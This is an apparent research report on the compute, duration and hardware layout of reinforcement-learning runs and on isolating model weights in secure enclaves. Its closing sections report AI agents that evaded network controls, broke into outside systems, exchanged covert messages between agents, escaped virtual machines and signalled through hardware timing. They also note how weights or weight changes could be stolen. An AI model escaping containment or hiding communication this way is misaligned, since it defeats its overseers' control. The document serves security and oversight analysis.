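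In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that post-training for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining when the model came out. They thought Google had increased this ratio for Gemini 3, but that it was still small compared with other laboratories' ratios. They put the ratio for Alibaba's Qwen at around 5%. They do not explain how they got these figures, and post-training includes more than RL. Epoch AI has no FLOP figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so even an accurate percentage would not be enough to calculate a number of chips.

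If the estimates are roughly right, competing companies divided their compute between pretraining and post-training very differently. Google used less than a twentieth as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it, while xAI claimed a few months later to have used equal amounts for Grok 4. An enclave large enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training might have been far too small for Grok 4's. xAI's announcement alone is not enough evidence that equal compute is the industry norm.

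OpenAI reused GPT-4o as a base model, and Kourabi and Patel write that post-training and more RL compute alone drove the improvement in OpenAI's models for 18 months. If so, an enclave built in 2024 would have contained all of the progress from o1 to GPT-5, and only one base model would have had to be carried in. But a thief who copied that base model in 2024 would have had the foundation of every flagship in the series and lacked only the RL. Kourabi and Patel add that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so later models may not follow this pattern.

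It is also hard to predict how much RL compute a given improvement now requires. The philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's o1 charts to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute. In a 2026 article, Epoch objects that this estimate relies on slopes from a handful of points on an axis without numbers. Epoch also cites an experiment in which a newer RL method raised accuracy more than twice as much as GRPO for the same growth in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Epoch thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1, because OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a small part of the total cost.

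More efficient methods may improve what a company gets from its RL phase without making the phase any smaller. Amodei writes in his essay that, in his experience, companies put savings of this kind entirely into training more capable models, because better models are so valuable. A developer that only wanted to repeat o3's gains could use such methods to do so on fewer chips, which would seem to favour a small enclave.

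Financial disclosures give totals for whole companies. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per H100-hour, the full amount would buy about 5 billion chip-hours, about forty times what RL for Grok 4 took on the equal chip-hours reading. Anthropic could evidently afford a far larger RL phase than Grok 4's. But the total also covers pretraining, experiments and serving customers, and Epoch's summary does not break it down.

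TechCrunch reported on the stock-market filing of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Capital spending on AI reached $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Colossus and its successor, Colossus II, together provide a gigawatt of computing. That is about four times the power that the 200,000 chips of 2025 would draw under Epoch's assumptions, and newer chips do more computation per watt. The filing also describes plans for Grok models with several trillion weights. If xAI still runs RL at pretraining scale, the RL phase for such a model could be several times the size of Grok 4's, but the reported figures do not separate RL from xAI's other computing.

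## Documented runs: how many chips, for how many days

Smaller developers have disclosed more about their RL runs than the largest companies have. Several have published the number of chips in a run, the time it took, or both. Most of these runs are far smaller than Grok 4's, but the figures come from the developers' own records and are the best evidence on how long RL takes.

### DeepSeek-R1, as estimated and as disclosed

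When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say what the model had cost to train. Epoch AI's early estimate was that RL used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. That corresponds to about 2 trillion tokens generated during RL.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek disclosed its own figures later in 2025, in documents accompanying the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*. The updated paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists two runs, both on 512 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. The first run trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from pretraining to RL, and took 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. The second trained R1 itself and took about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek used another 5,000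 chip-hours to create examples for fine-tuning. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was $294,000.

Pretraining V3 took 2,664,000 chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The two RL jobs together therefore used about 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining, a quarter of the share Epoch had estimated. The R1 job alone used 1.5% as many.

The FLOP estimate was further off than the cost estimate. Even at full speed with 16-bit numbers, 512 H800s could have performed only 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP in the time DeepSeek reports, less than Epoch's 6 × 10²³. At a more realistic utilisation of 10–20%, the two jobs would have performed between 5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. The error probably came from the number of tokens. V3 has 37 billion active weights, so generating a token and learning from it takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which matches Epoch's figures. At that rate, the disclosed chip time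 would have covered only about 170 to 340 billion tokens, not 2 trillion.

This also lowers the bottom of the estimated range for o3. That figure, 17 million H100-hours, was ten times Epoch's figure for R1, but ten times DeepSeek's disclosed chip-hours is only 1.4 million. The top of the range does not depend on R1, so the range widens and the estimate of o3's RL compute becomes even less certain.

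Press coverage made the run look shorter than it was. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, gives the training time as 80 hours on 512 chips. Those 80 hours account for only $82,000 of the headline cost. Most of the rest was spent on R1-Zero. An enclave would probably have had to host both training runs, since R1-Zero was a strong reasoning model of the same size. DeepSeek also ran preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion weights, using older A100 chips, and could have run them outside the enclave.

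### Other published runs

MiniMax used the same number of chips for longer. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes the RL run for a reasoning model with 456 billion weights, 45.9 billion of them active. The run took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in rent. Before RL, MiniMax continued pretraining its base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.9 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation. The RL run used about 13% as many chip-hours, and that percentage would be lower if the original pretraining were included.

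*Olmo 3* (2025), from the American non-profit research institute Ai2, gives the most complete timetable. It reports how long each stage took for a model with 32 billion weights, including crashes and restarts. Pretraining took about 47 days on up to 1,024 H100s, or roughly a million chip-hours. The first RL runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to technical problems. After releasing the model, Ai2 continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Those 21 days alone used 11% as many chip-hours as pretraining.

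Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, reports a much larger run in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Xiaomi used "thousands of GPUs in a single run" and spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger of two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller, Flash. At $2 per chip-hour, the Pro run would have taken 1.3 million chip-hours, equivalent to 3,000 chips running for 18 days. Pro has 42 billion active weights and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. If pretraining ran at 30% utilisation, RL used roughly 18% as much chip time as pretraining.

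Some RL stages are tiny. The 460 million tokens of RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning would take about 110 H100-hours at 10% utilisation, and Epoch AI estimates that this stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. The Indian company Gnani used 763 chip-hours for the released RL run in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, compared with about 52,000 for its other training. The run's 40 updates raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 51% to 86%, but Gnani could reproduce 94% of that gain by changing only how often the model put its final answer in the box where the grading software looked for it. A large score gain is therefore weak evidence of a large RL run.

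The *Glasseek* project (2026) trained a small Qwen model to do research by searching. RL took 48 hours on 32 chips, or 1,536 chip-hours, compared with 240 chip-hours for the fine-tuning before it.

The table also includes two runs from earlier sections, for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Reflection's Beam. The symbol ≈ marks values calculated from published figures. Where the developer gave no chip-hours, these calculations use $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation in pretraining.

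| Model | Published | Chips | RL chip-hours | Days | RL as a share of pretraining chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 512 H800 | 101,000 | 8 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 512 H800 | 41,000 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | 576 H100 | 140,000 | ≈10 | ≈0.4% |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 512 H800 | ≈258,000 | 21 | below ≈13% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | 224 H100 | ≈113,000 in the last 21 days | ≈26 | at least ≈11% |
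| Gnani's Indic model | October 2026 | – | 763 | – | 1.5% of Gnani's other training |
| Glasseek | October 2026 | 32 | 1,536 | 2 | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | October 2026 | thousands | ≈450,000 | – | ≈11% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | thousands | ≈1.3 million | – | ≈18% |
| Beam | 2026 | up to 10,500 GB300 | up to 7.1 million | ≈28 | up to ≈220% |

The figures in the last column would be very different in FLOP. Xiaomi charts 30 updates for Pro, each using about 3 billion tokens. If that was the whole run, generating and learning from those tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of the pretraining total, although RL took 18% as much chip time as pretraining. Slow generation alone can't easily explain a gap of about forty times. The FLOP count also leaves out the models that graded the rollouts, the rollouts that Xiaomi discarded and the extra arithmetic that very long texts require, and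 the run may have continued past 30 updates. Whatever the explanation, a building sized from the FLOP ratio would have been far too small.

### A run, a phase and the calendar

The duration of RL can mean the length of one run, the length of the whole RL phase, or the time from a finished base model to a release. DeepSeek reports 80 hours of RL for R1 and 278 hours for R1 and R1-Zero combined. Neither figure includes the time staff spent between jobs deciding what to do next.

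According to Ai2's timetable, the first RL runs lasted about five days. Post-training took nine days in total, including two days of fine-tuning and several days of training on pairs of better and worse answers. By Olmo 3.1, the best run had continued for about 26 days, and at least 30 days had passed since Ai2 finished the base model.

Ai2 could move this fast because it had developed its methods on models with 7 billion weights or fewer. It warns that major changes or new research ideas could have made the timetable much longer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. Its example is Tülu 3, an earlier recipe whose development took roughly a thousand or more experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-weight models.

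Experiments on such small models could stay outside an enclave, but some problems only show up at full size. Xiaomi compared two RL runs of Pro that differed only in whether RL could change the router, the part of the model that chooses which weights handle each token. When RL could change it, the router sent more and more of the work to a few groups of weights. Over 20 updates, the load on the busiest group rose from 6 to 16 times the average. Xiaomi therefore froze the router for its main run. A trial of 20 updates uses a lot of compute relative to a charted run of 30, and it involves a complete, partly trained copy of the company's best model.

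After its main run, Xiaomi also trained separate teacher models for different kinds of task, some with RL and some by imitation, and then trained the final model to match their outputs. An enclave would have to host this work too, or let valuable weights leave before they were finished. The length of the final run is therefore a poor guide to how long the enclave would be in use, because the company would have to occupy it and protect the weights in it from the start of the phase to its end.

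### Why more chips stop helping

In pretraining, a developer can shorten the job considerably by spreading each batch of text over more chips. In RL this works less well, because updates come in sequence and each one normally needs rollouts from a recent version of the model. The length of a simple, synchronous run is:

run time = number of updates × (time for rollouts + time for scoring + time for learning)

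Zhou and colleagues report that an RL update often takes minutes and sometimes more than an hour, while an update in other kinds of training usually takes seconds. Gnani's main stage of continued pretraining made about 58,000 updates over four days, at around six seconds each. Glasseek made only 100 updates in two days, at about 29 minutes each.

Much of that time can be spent waiting for the slowest rollout. In the mathematics training that Zhou and colleagues studied, half of the answers were shorter than about 8,400 tokens, but the longest reached the limit of 32,000. Extra chips can split a batch of answers between them, but they cannot split a single answer in the same way. Some extra hardware can speed up each token, but only to a point. Tools add delays that more AI chips cannot shorten, such as waiting for a test suite that takes ten minutes to run.

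As a simplified example, suppose a run needs 500 updates. Each update requires waiting 20 minutes for the slowest rollout. It also requires other work that would take 1,000 chips 40 minutes and divides evenly among any number of chips.

| Chips | Minutes per update | Days for the run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 180 | 63 | 375,000 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 21 | 500,000 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 14 | 667,000 |
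| 10,000 | 24 | 8 | 2,000,000 |

Going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 makes the run only two and a half times as fast and uses four times as many chip-hours. The run would take at least seven days with any number of chips. Zhou and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained two models with 235 billion weights each on only 256 and 128 chips. They say they did not use many more chips because RL scaled poorly.

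In the example, a facility with 250 chips takes only three times as long as one with 1,000, despite having a quarter of the chips, because its chips spend less time idle. The chip-hours used on a very large cluster can therefore overstate how many a small enclave would need for the same training.

Developers can also use more chips by putting more rollouts into each update. Glasseek used 128 rollouts per update, while Xiaomi used about 25,000. If larger batches let the model learn more from each update, the run needs fewer updates and can finish sooner on a large cluster. But the benefit diminishes as batches grow. In preliminary tests, Xiaomi found that its usual method of adjusting the weights became less efficient with larger batches, so it switched to another method before RL began. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of updates. In a test on a model with 32 billion weights,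 MiniMax's new RL method matched an existing one in half as many updates.

### Letting the trainer run ahead

Asynchronous training reduces the waiting by letting the trainer accept rollouts from slightly outdated versions of the model. Developers limit how old a rollout may be, and Xiaomi set its limit at four versions.

Xiaomi also used partial rollouts. When enough rollouts have finished to fill a batch, the system pauses the unfinished ones, updates the weights and then resumes them with the new version of the model. A task that takes hours therefore no longer delays the update. However, the new version has to reprocess all the text so far, because the working memory that the old version built up no longer matches the new weights.

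Another problem is that if the trainer takes whichever rollouts finish first, the model gets less practice on long tasks. Xiaomi drew tasks from 25 sources, and the average rollout from the slowest source took 66 times as long as the average from the fastest. Its system therefore starts more rollouts from the slow sources in advance. With this method, collecting the first batch after a start took about 1.8 times as long as in continuous operation, so Xiaomi reused stored rollouts for that batch to shorten the delay. The delay recurs at every restart, and both of Xiaomi's runs had several interruptions, including faults in chip memory and a network failure that cut off the grading model.

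Updates still happen in sequence, and the limit on rollout age sets a minimum average time between them. If a task takes six hours and its rollout may span no more than four updates, the updates have to be at least 90 minutes apart on average, or the developer has to discard that rollout. A higher limit allows more frequent updates, but the model then learns from behaviour it may no longer show. As developers train models on longer tasks, they have to accept older rollouts, less frequent updates or more discarded rollouts.

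Asynchronous training also removes some of the small enclave's advantage. If a large cluster no longer sits idle while slow rollouts finish, it wastes fewer chip-hours, so a facility with a quarter of the chips takes closer to four times as long to complete the same run.

### How much of this applies to frontier runs

The sizes in the table are a poor guide to the largest companies' runs. If Grok 4's RL took 123 million H100-hours, as the equal chip-hours reading implies, it was nearly 500 times as large as MiniMax-M1's. A GB300 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so Beam's run comes to at most 16 million H100-hours, about an eighth of the Grok 4 figure.

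The companies that publish these figures are also unrepresentative. DeepSeek and MiniMax trained on chips made to comply with American export rules, and MiniMax presents its low cost as an achievement. Some developers, including Microsoft and Nvidia, reduced the RL they needed by learning from other developers' stronger models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, though they don't say whether M1 benefited. A company with no stronger model to copy would probably need more RL to reach the same level.

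Duration seems to vary much less than size. Among the five runs with at least 100,000 chip-hours and a known length, chip-hours vary by a factor of about 70, from R1-Zero to Beam, but length ranges only from 8 to 28 days. Developers mostly made runs larger by adding chips rather than weeks. Commercial pressure is a likely reason, because a model that spends six months in RL will face newer competitors when it comes out. Frontier runs probably also last weeks rather than many months, though five runs is a small sample and a frontier RL phase may contain many runs. In an enclave with far fewer chips than the company's ordinary clusters, runs of the same size would therefore take much longer than developers have so far chosen.

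Xiaomi's results make the link between compute and capability less clear. With an RL budget of $2.6 million, the company came close to recent frontier models in programming. Its finished MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 71.9 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, compared with 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. Newer models have since replaced those three, and Pro was well behind them at exploiting software vulnerabilities, scoring 47.9 on ExploitBench against 70 or more. An enclave with 3,000 chips could have hosted Xiaomi's RL run.

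But Pro had much of its ability before RL began. The previous model in the series scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, while Pro scored 58.4 before RL and 72.6 after it. Most of the improvement over the previous model came from pretraining, fine-tuning and an intermediate stage in which Xiaomi trained the model on examples of AI agents at work. If Xiaomi had isolated only the RL, the ordinary data centre would still have held a model that scored 58.4.

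## Where the hardware of a run sits and which parts hold the weights

An RL run, such as Xiaomi's on 3,000 chips, consists of several systems that pass data to one another, and developers sometimes put them in different buildings or on different continents. Only some of these systems ever hold a complete copy of the model, so the layout determines how many places a thief could steal it from.

### The parts of a run

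Zhou and colleagues trained their two models with 235 billion weights on chips that alternated between producing rollouts and updating the weights. Larger runs usually use separate chips for each job, so they have the following parts.

| Part | Does it hold the weights being trained? | What makes it grow | Connection it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer chips | Yes, plus the data needed to continue training | Larger models, more and longer rollouts per update | Very fast links among themselves |
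| Rollout chips | Yes, one complete copy per group of chips | More and longer rollouts | New weights after each update |
| Environment servers | No | More rollouts in progress at once | Small messages over a reliable link |
| Scoring models | Usually only another model's weights | More rollouts that need a judge | Finished rollouts in, scores out |
| Storage | Yes, in checkpoints and weight updates | Larger models, more frequent saving | High bandwidth to the trainer |
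| Evaluation machines | Yes, a complete copy | More frequent testing | One copy of the weights per test |

The trainer chips hold the most data. Besides the weights, they store a more precise copy of each weight and running statistics on its recent changes, which the training algorithm uses for the next update. Beam's weights take up about 1 terabyte at 16 bits each, but according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a full checkpoint of the RL run was 14.5 terabytes, and Reflection saved one every two updates. Trainer chips have to combine their results at every update, so developers normally keep them together on the fastest network available.

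Rollout chips hold less, but enough to run the model. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so a group of chips shares each copy. Reflection used 64 chips in each rack, so its 8,576 rollout chips took up 134 racks. If each copy stayed within one rack, which would fit how Reflection placed its jobs, the rollout chips held at least 134 complete copies of Beam at once. The rollout machines also passed new weights to each other to reduce the load on the trainer.

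Rollout chips may also hold several versions of the model. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system at the Chinese company Meituan in which a long rollout finishes on the version of the model that started it, while newer rollouts use newer versions. This avoids reprocessing a rollout's text after every update, but it keeps several recent versions in memory.

Environments mostly run on ordinary servers. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for Epoch AI, give as examples a code repository, an imitation of the Airbnb website and a copy of Excel. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training system at Alibaba, reports that one exchange between model and environment carries between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes, and that a rollout can involve hundreds or thousands of exchanges. Delays and dropped connections therefore do more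 harm than low bandwidth. In one of the paper's tests, an update took 366 seconds on average when all the environments worked and 513 seconds when some failed. In production, such failures happened about once every ten updates.

An environment server receives every action the model takes on it. Someone who recorded enough of these actions could train another model to imitate the first, but they would not have the first model's weights.

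Scoring is harder to classify. Often the environment just runs tests. If a second model acts as judge, its weights stay fixed, and it can run almost anywhere. But if the judge is one of the company's own best models, its weights need protection too. Some RL algorithms also compare the model with a reference copy, usually frozen before RL began, so the machines that run this comparison hold the base model.

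Judge models can also leave hardware idle. Gao and colleagues set aside four chips for a small judge model and found that their average utilisation was only 7.4%, because finished rollouts arrive in bursts. Moving the judge to a shared cloud service raised utilisation to 88%. An isolated facility couldn't use an outside service, so it would need other work for those chips between bursts.

### How the chips divide between rollouts and updates

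At its largest, Beam's run had about 4.5 rollout chips for every trainer chip, so 82% of the AI chips were producing rollouts. Even with a split like this, the trainer may have to wait for rollouts. In a test with a small Qwen model on programming tasks, *PEARL* (2026) gave rollouts four times as many chips as training, and rollouts still took 81.8% of the run's time.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes how Alibaba trained a model that operates a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The run used 512 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, split evenly between training and rollouts. It made 1,000 updates in about five days and kept up to 2,000 environments active on separate servers. One likely reason for the even split is that such a model reads many images but writes only short commands, and reading is much faster than writing.

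Estimates of the share of time spent on rollouts, rather than the share of chips, also vary. Hu and colleagues put it at 50–80% of each update, and *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia and Aalto University, puts it at over 70%. In a test on 32 chips by Gao and colleagues, writing text took 54% of the time, updating the weights 23% and starting environments 15%.

The best type of chip also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared two H800s with six H20s, a slower Nvidia chip with faster memory, at about the same total cost. On a game with many short turns, rollouts on the H800s took as little as 53% of the time they took on the H20s. On mathematics problems with long answers, rollouts on the H20s took between 49% and 79% of the time they took on the H800s. A company with several clusters can send each task to the chips that suit it. An enclave would have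 to stock both types or run some of the work inefficiently.

### Composer 2 and its spread across regions

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) is the most detailed account of a commercial run spread across several regions. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights that anyone can download. It continued pretraining the model on code, then trained it with RL on programming tasks. The production RL job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four.

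Cursor split the job into four services, for training, rollouts, environments and evaluation, so that each could grow or fail separately. Several times during the run, other services went partly or completely down while training continued.

The environments ran on Anyrun, Cursor's own system for running untrusted code. Each environment is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and can include a browser and a graphical desktop. One Anyrun cluster manages hundreds of thousands of these machines and can start more than 500 a second. Cursor can save a machine's memory partway through a rollout, so that it can recover long rollouts after a failure. Anyrun also runs products that Cursor sells to customers. Cursor kept a second copy of the servers behind its programming tool to support some of the model's tools.

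An outside company, Fireworks AI, ran the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every update, Cursor's trainer chips compared the new weights with the last version they had sent, compressed the differences and uploaded them to shared cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded the differences and rebuilt the new weights from them, so it needed no direct connection to the trainer. Rollouts could switch to the new weights partway through.

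The differences came to "a handful of gigabytes" per update. A full copy at 16 bits per weight would be about 2 terabytes, hundreds of times as much. If an update took ten minutes, sending 5 gigabytes would require about 67 megabits per second, a speed many home internet connections reach. Sending the full copy in the same time would require about 28 gigabits per second.

Fireworks AI adds that it reused production capacity for the rollouts, and says production and training can share such capacity. Evaluation created more copies of the weights, because to test a checkpoint, Cursor assigned chips to an evaluation service and sent the checkpoint to them, across regions if necessary.

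### Why RL can be spread out more easily than pretraining

In pretraining, every chip depends on the others. Each group of chips works out how all the weights should change in response to its share of the text, and the groups have to combine these results before starting the next batch, usually every few seconds. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate that one set of results for a model with 32 billion weights takes up 128 gigabytes. Combining results less often reduces the traffic between groups but also changes how the model learns.

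The trainer chips in an RL run have the same problem, but they are often a minority. Groups of rollout chips work on separate tasks and don't depend on each other. They only need new weights after each update, typically every few minutes, and asynchronous training lets them keep working with slightly old weights until the new ones arrive. A rollout failure is also less disruptive. Reflection could replace a broken rollout machine while training continued, but it had to restart the job from the last checkpoint when a trainer failed.

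Sending complete weights over long distances would still be slow. Jiang and colleagues put the time to move a trillion-weight checkpoint between two regions of Amazon's cloud at 87.5 minutes. But in six open models they examined, an RL update changed only 0.6–1.2% of the stored values, so almost the whole transfer would repeat numbers the rollout chips already had. In tests on models with 30 billion to a trillion weights, sending only the changes was 12 to 40 times as fast, even with 3–5% of the values assumed to change.

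Miahi and Belilovsky trace this to rounding. The common 16-bit format is so coarse that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004. A typical RL update moves a weight by only about 0.000003, because larger steps make training unstable. The trainer's more precise copy records these small changes, but the 16-bit copy stays the same until enough of them in one direction have added up. For a model with 7 billion weights and 50 seconds between updates, sending only the changes that appear in the 16-bit copy lowered the bandwidth needed to keep chips 90% busy from about 20 gigabits per second to 0.2.

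The machines generating rollouts send the trainer more data than the text alone. Models such as Kimi K2.5 use only some groups of their weights for each token, and Cursor's trainer had to use the same groups that were used during the rollout. In a model with 50 layers that each use eight groups, identifying those groups adds 400 numbers for every token. The trainer doesn't need these numbers immediately, so an ordinary long-distance connection can still be enough.

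Some developers spread their AI chips less widely. *ROSE* (2026) describes training and rollout clusters that sit together on fast links, while the clusters that serve customers are sometimes in other data centres. It proposes borrowing those customer clusters for rollouts when demand jumps. Reflection spread its environments over four regions but connected its trainer and main rollout racks through one fast network. By contrast, *AuroraRL* (2026) trains on chips in widely separated locations, again sending only the changed weights.

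Patel and AJ argued in 2025 that RL needs a lot of compute, but not all in one place. They reported that at least one laboratory was already using idle customer-serving clusters to generate training data. Cursor is a single case, though, and it started from a model anyone could download. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own base model may be less willing to put copies on a partner's machines.

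### More sites mean more copies to protect

A thief could have tried to steal Composer 2 from the training cluster, the cloud storage, any of the rollout clusters in the United States and Europe, or the evaluation machines. Cursor did not run all of these itself, so its own security measures could not have protected the model everywhere. Breaking into the least secure rollout cluster would have given the thief an immediately usable copy of the model, though without the extra data needed to resume training exactly where Cursor left off.

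Securing only the trainer, where the learning takes place, would therefore achieve little. In Beam's case, it would have protected 1,920 of about 10,500 AI chips and left all the rollout copies of the weights outside the secured area. The parts of an RL run that hold the most copies of the weights are among the easiest to move to other sites.

Someone who has already stolen the base model from the less secure data centre needs to steal only the changes that RL made to it. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which RL changed only 5–30% of a model's weights by the end of training, on a coarse comparison. For a model with a trillion weights, the changed weights would take up 100 to 600 gigabytes at 16 bits each, plus a list of their positions, compared with 2 terabytes for the full model. This range may not apply to the longest frontier runs, which make many more updates. But a limit on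 outgoing data that would stop the theft of a full model might not stop the theft of the changes.

A developer can still keep all the copies in one place. Qwen-CUA's training and rollout chips came to only 64 servers, and a fast local network makes sending weights easier. But the developer then can't borrow chips from outside clusters when it temporarily needs more rollout capacity. In Beam's run, the ratio of rollout chips to trainer chips ranged from 3.9 to 5.4 as the work changed. In an enclave, the developer would have to install enough chips for the busiest period or let the trainer wait for rollouts.

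## What an isolated enclave must contain

How much of this hardware has to sit in the secure area depends on how strictly the developer isolates it. The mildest form of isolation is to train without live internet access, so that the model cannot reach outside websites but the data centre keeps some outside connections. OpenAI has trained its most advanced models this way since October 2026. An air-gapped network can link several of a company's own sites, but nothing outside them. An enclave is a smaller zone within an air-gapped network, with extra limits on the software that runs there and the data that leaves. The draft SL5 standard goes much further than cutting off live internet access, combining an air-gapped network with enclaves inside it.

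### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI changed its practice after an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, in which its own models evaded the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the models got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to research machines. Agents that should have had no contact with each other also exchanged messages by writing files to it.

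OpenAI described its response to the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It halted every research-cluster run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused part of its development over safety. By 18 August, about six weeks after the incident, many workloads had yet to be moved to more secure environments, and OpenAI's largest planned RL run was on hold. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". An enclave has stricter rules, so a company that moved an existing RL system into one should expect at least as much disruption.

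A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved searching found a misconfigured DNS server, which translates web names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

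According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring while a model is still in research, because it does not yet trust alignment, the model's tendency to behave as intended, to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 lists three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce in research and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The output also stops if the system that gives these orders fails.

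OpenAI's training environment is still well short of air-gapped. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models now search a stored copy of the web, but that OpenAI considers full isolation impossible for now because tests need some outside links to run and to let staff watch them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. Some agents combined several bugs to escape their virtual machines, and others passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, though it expects future models to discover flaws it does not know about. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities, according to *OpenAI resumes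 frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

OpenAI built these barriers to contain an unfinished model rather than to keep spies out. It also removes them before a release, when its staff start using the model in their daily work and the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Still, OpenAI's experience answers one objection to an enclave, since RL on frontier models evidently does not need the live internet.

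### The air-gapped network and its enclaves

The draft SL5 standard assumes a much stronger opponent, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state. They propose an air-gapped network for all development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models. The network may include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

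Every site on the network must follow rules adapted from those for American intelligence facilities. These require continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio leaks, and double interlocking doors that control entry. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

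Within this network, Weight Enclaves hold the "covered models", meaning those that have passed a capability threshold set by the company. Systems with direct access to the weights belong in an enclave, whether they are used for training, inference or research into a model's inner workings. The requirement depends on the model's capability, whatever its stage of training. If a base model passed the threshold before RL, the draft would put it in an enclave too, and a company could not meet the standard by isolating only the last stage.

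Each enclave must occupy a single physical facility. A company may have several enclaves but must not connect them directly by network. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks.

Only software that has been tested and cryptographically signed may run inside an enclave, and the AI chips themselves must check the signature. Engineers may not use interactive coding environments, where they type a command and see the result at once, though many would normally investigate a faulty training run this way. Xiaomi's two RL runs were each interrupted several times, and in an enclave any interruption that required new code would have left the chips idle while staff tested and signed it. Thiergart and colleagues allow much freer experimentation elsewhere on the air-gapped network, where researchers could reproduce a fault on a less sensitive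 model. But some faults appear only at full size, as Xiaomi found with its router.

The racks need metal enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a well-equipped spy can pick up and interpret. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary these emissions to send messages out. OpenAI's agents have since found a similar hidden channel in hardware timing, which makes this concern more credible. At 64 chips per rack, Beam's run would have needed about 164 shielded racks. The draft leaves open whether a less demanding specification would be enough.

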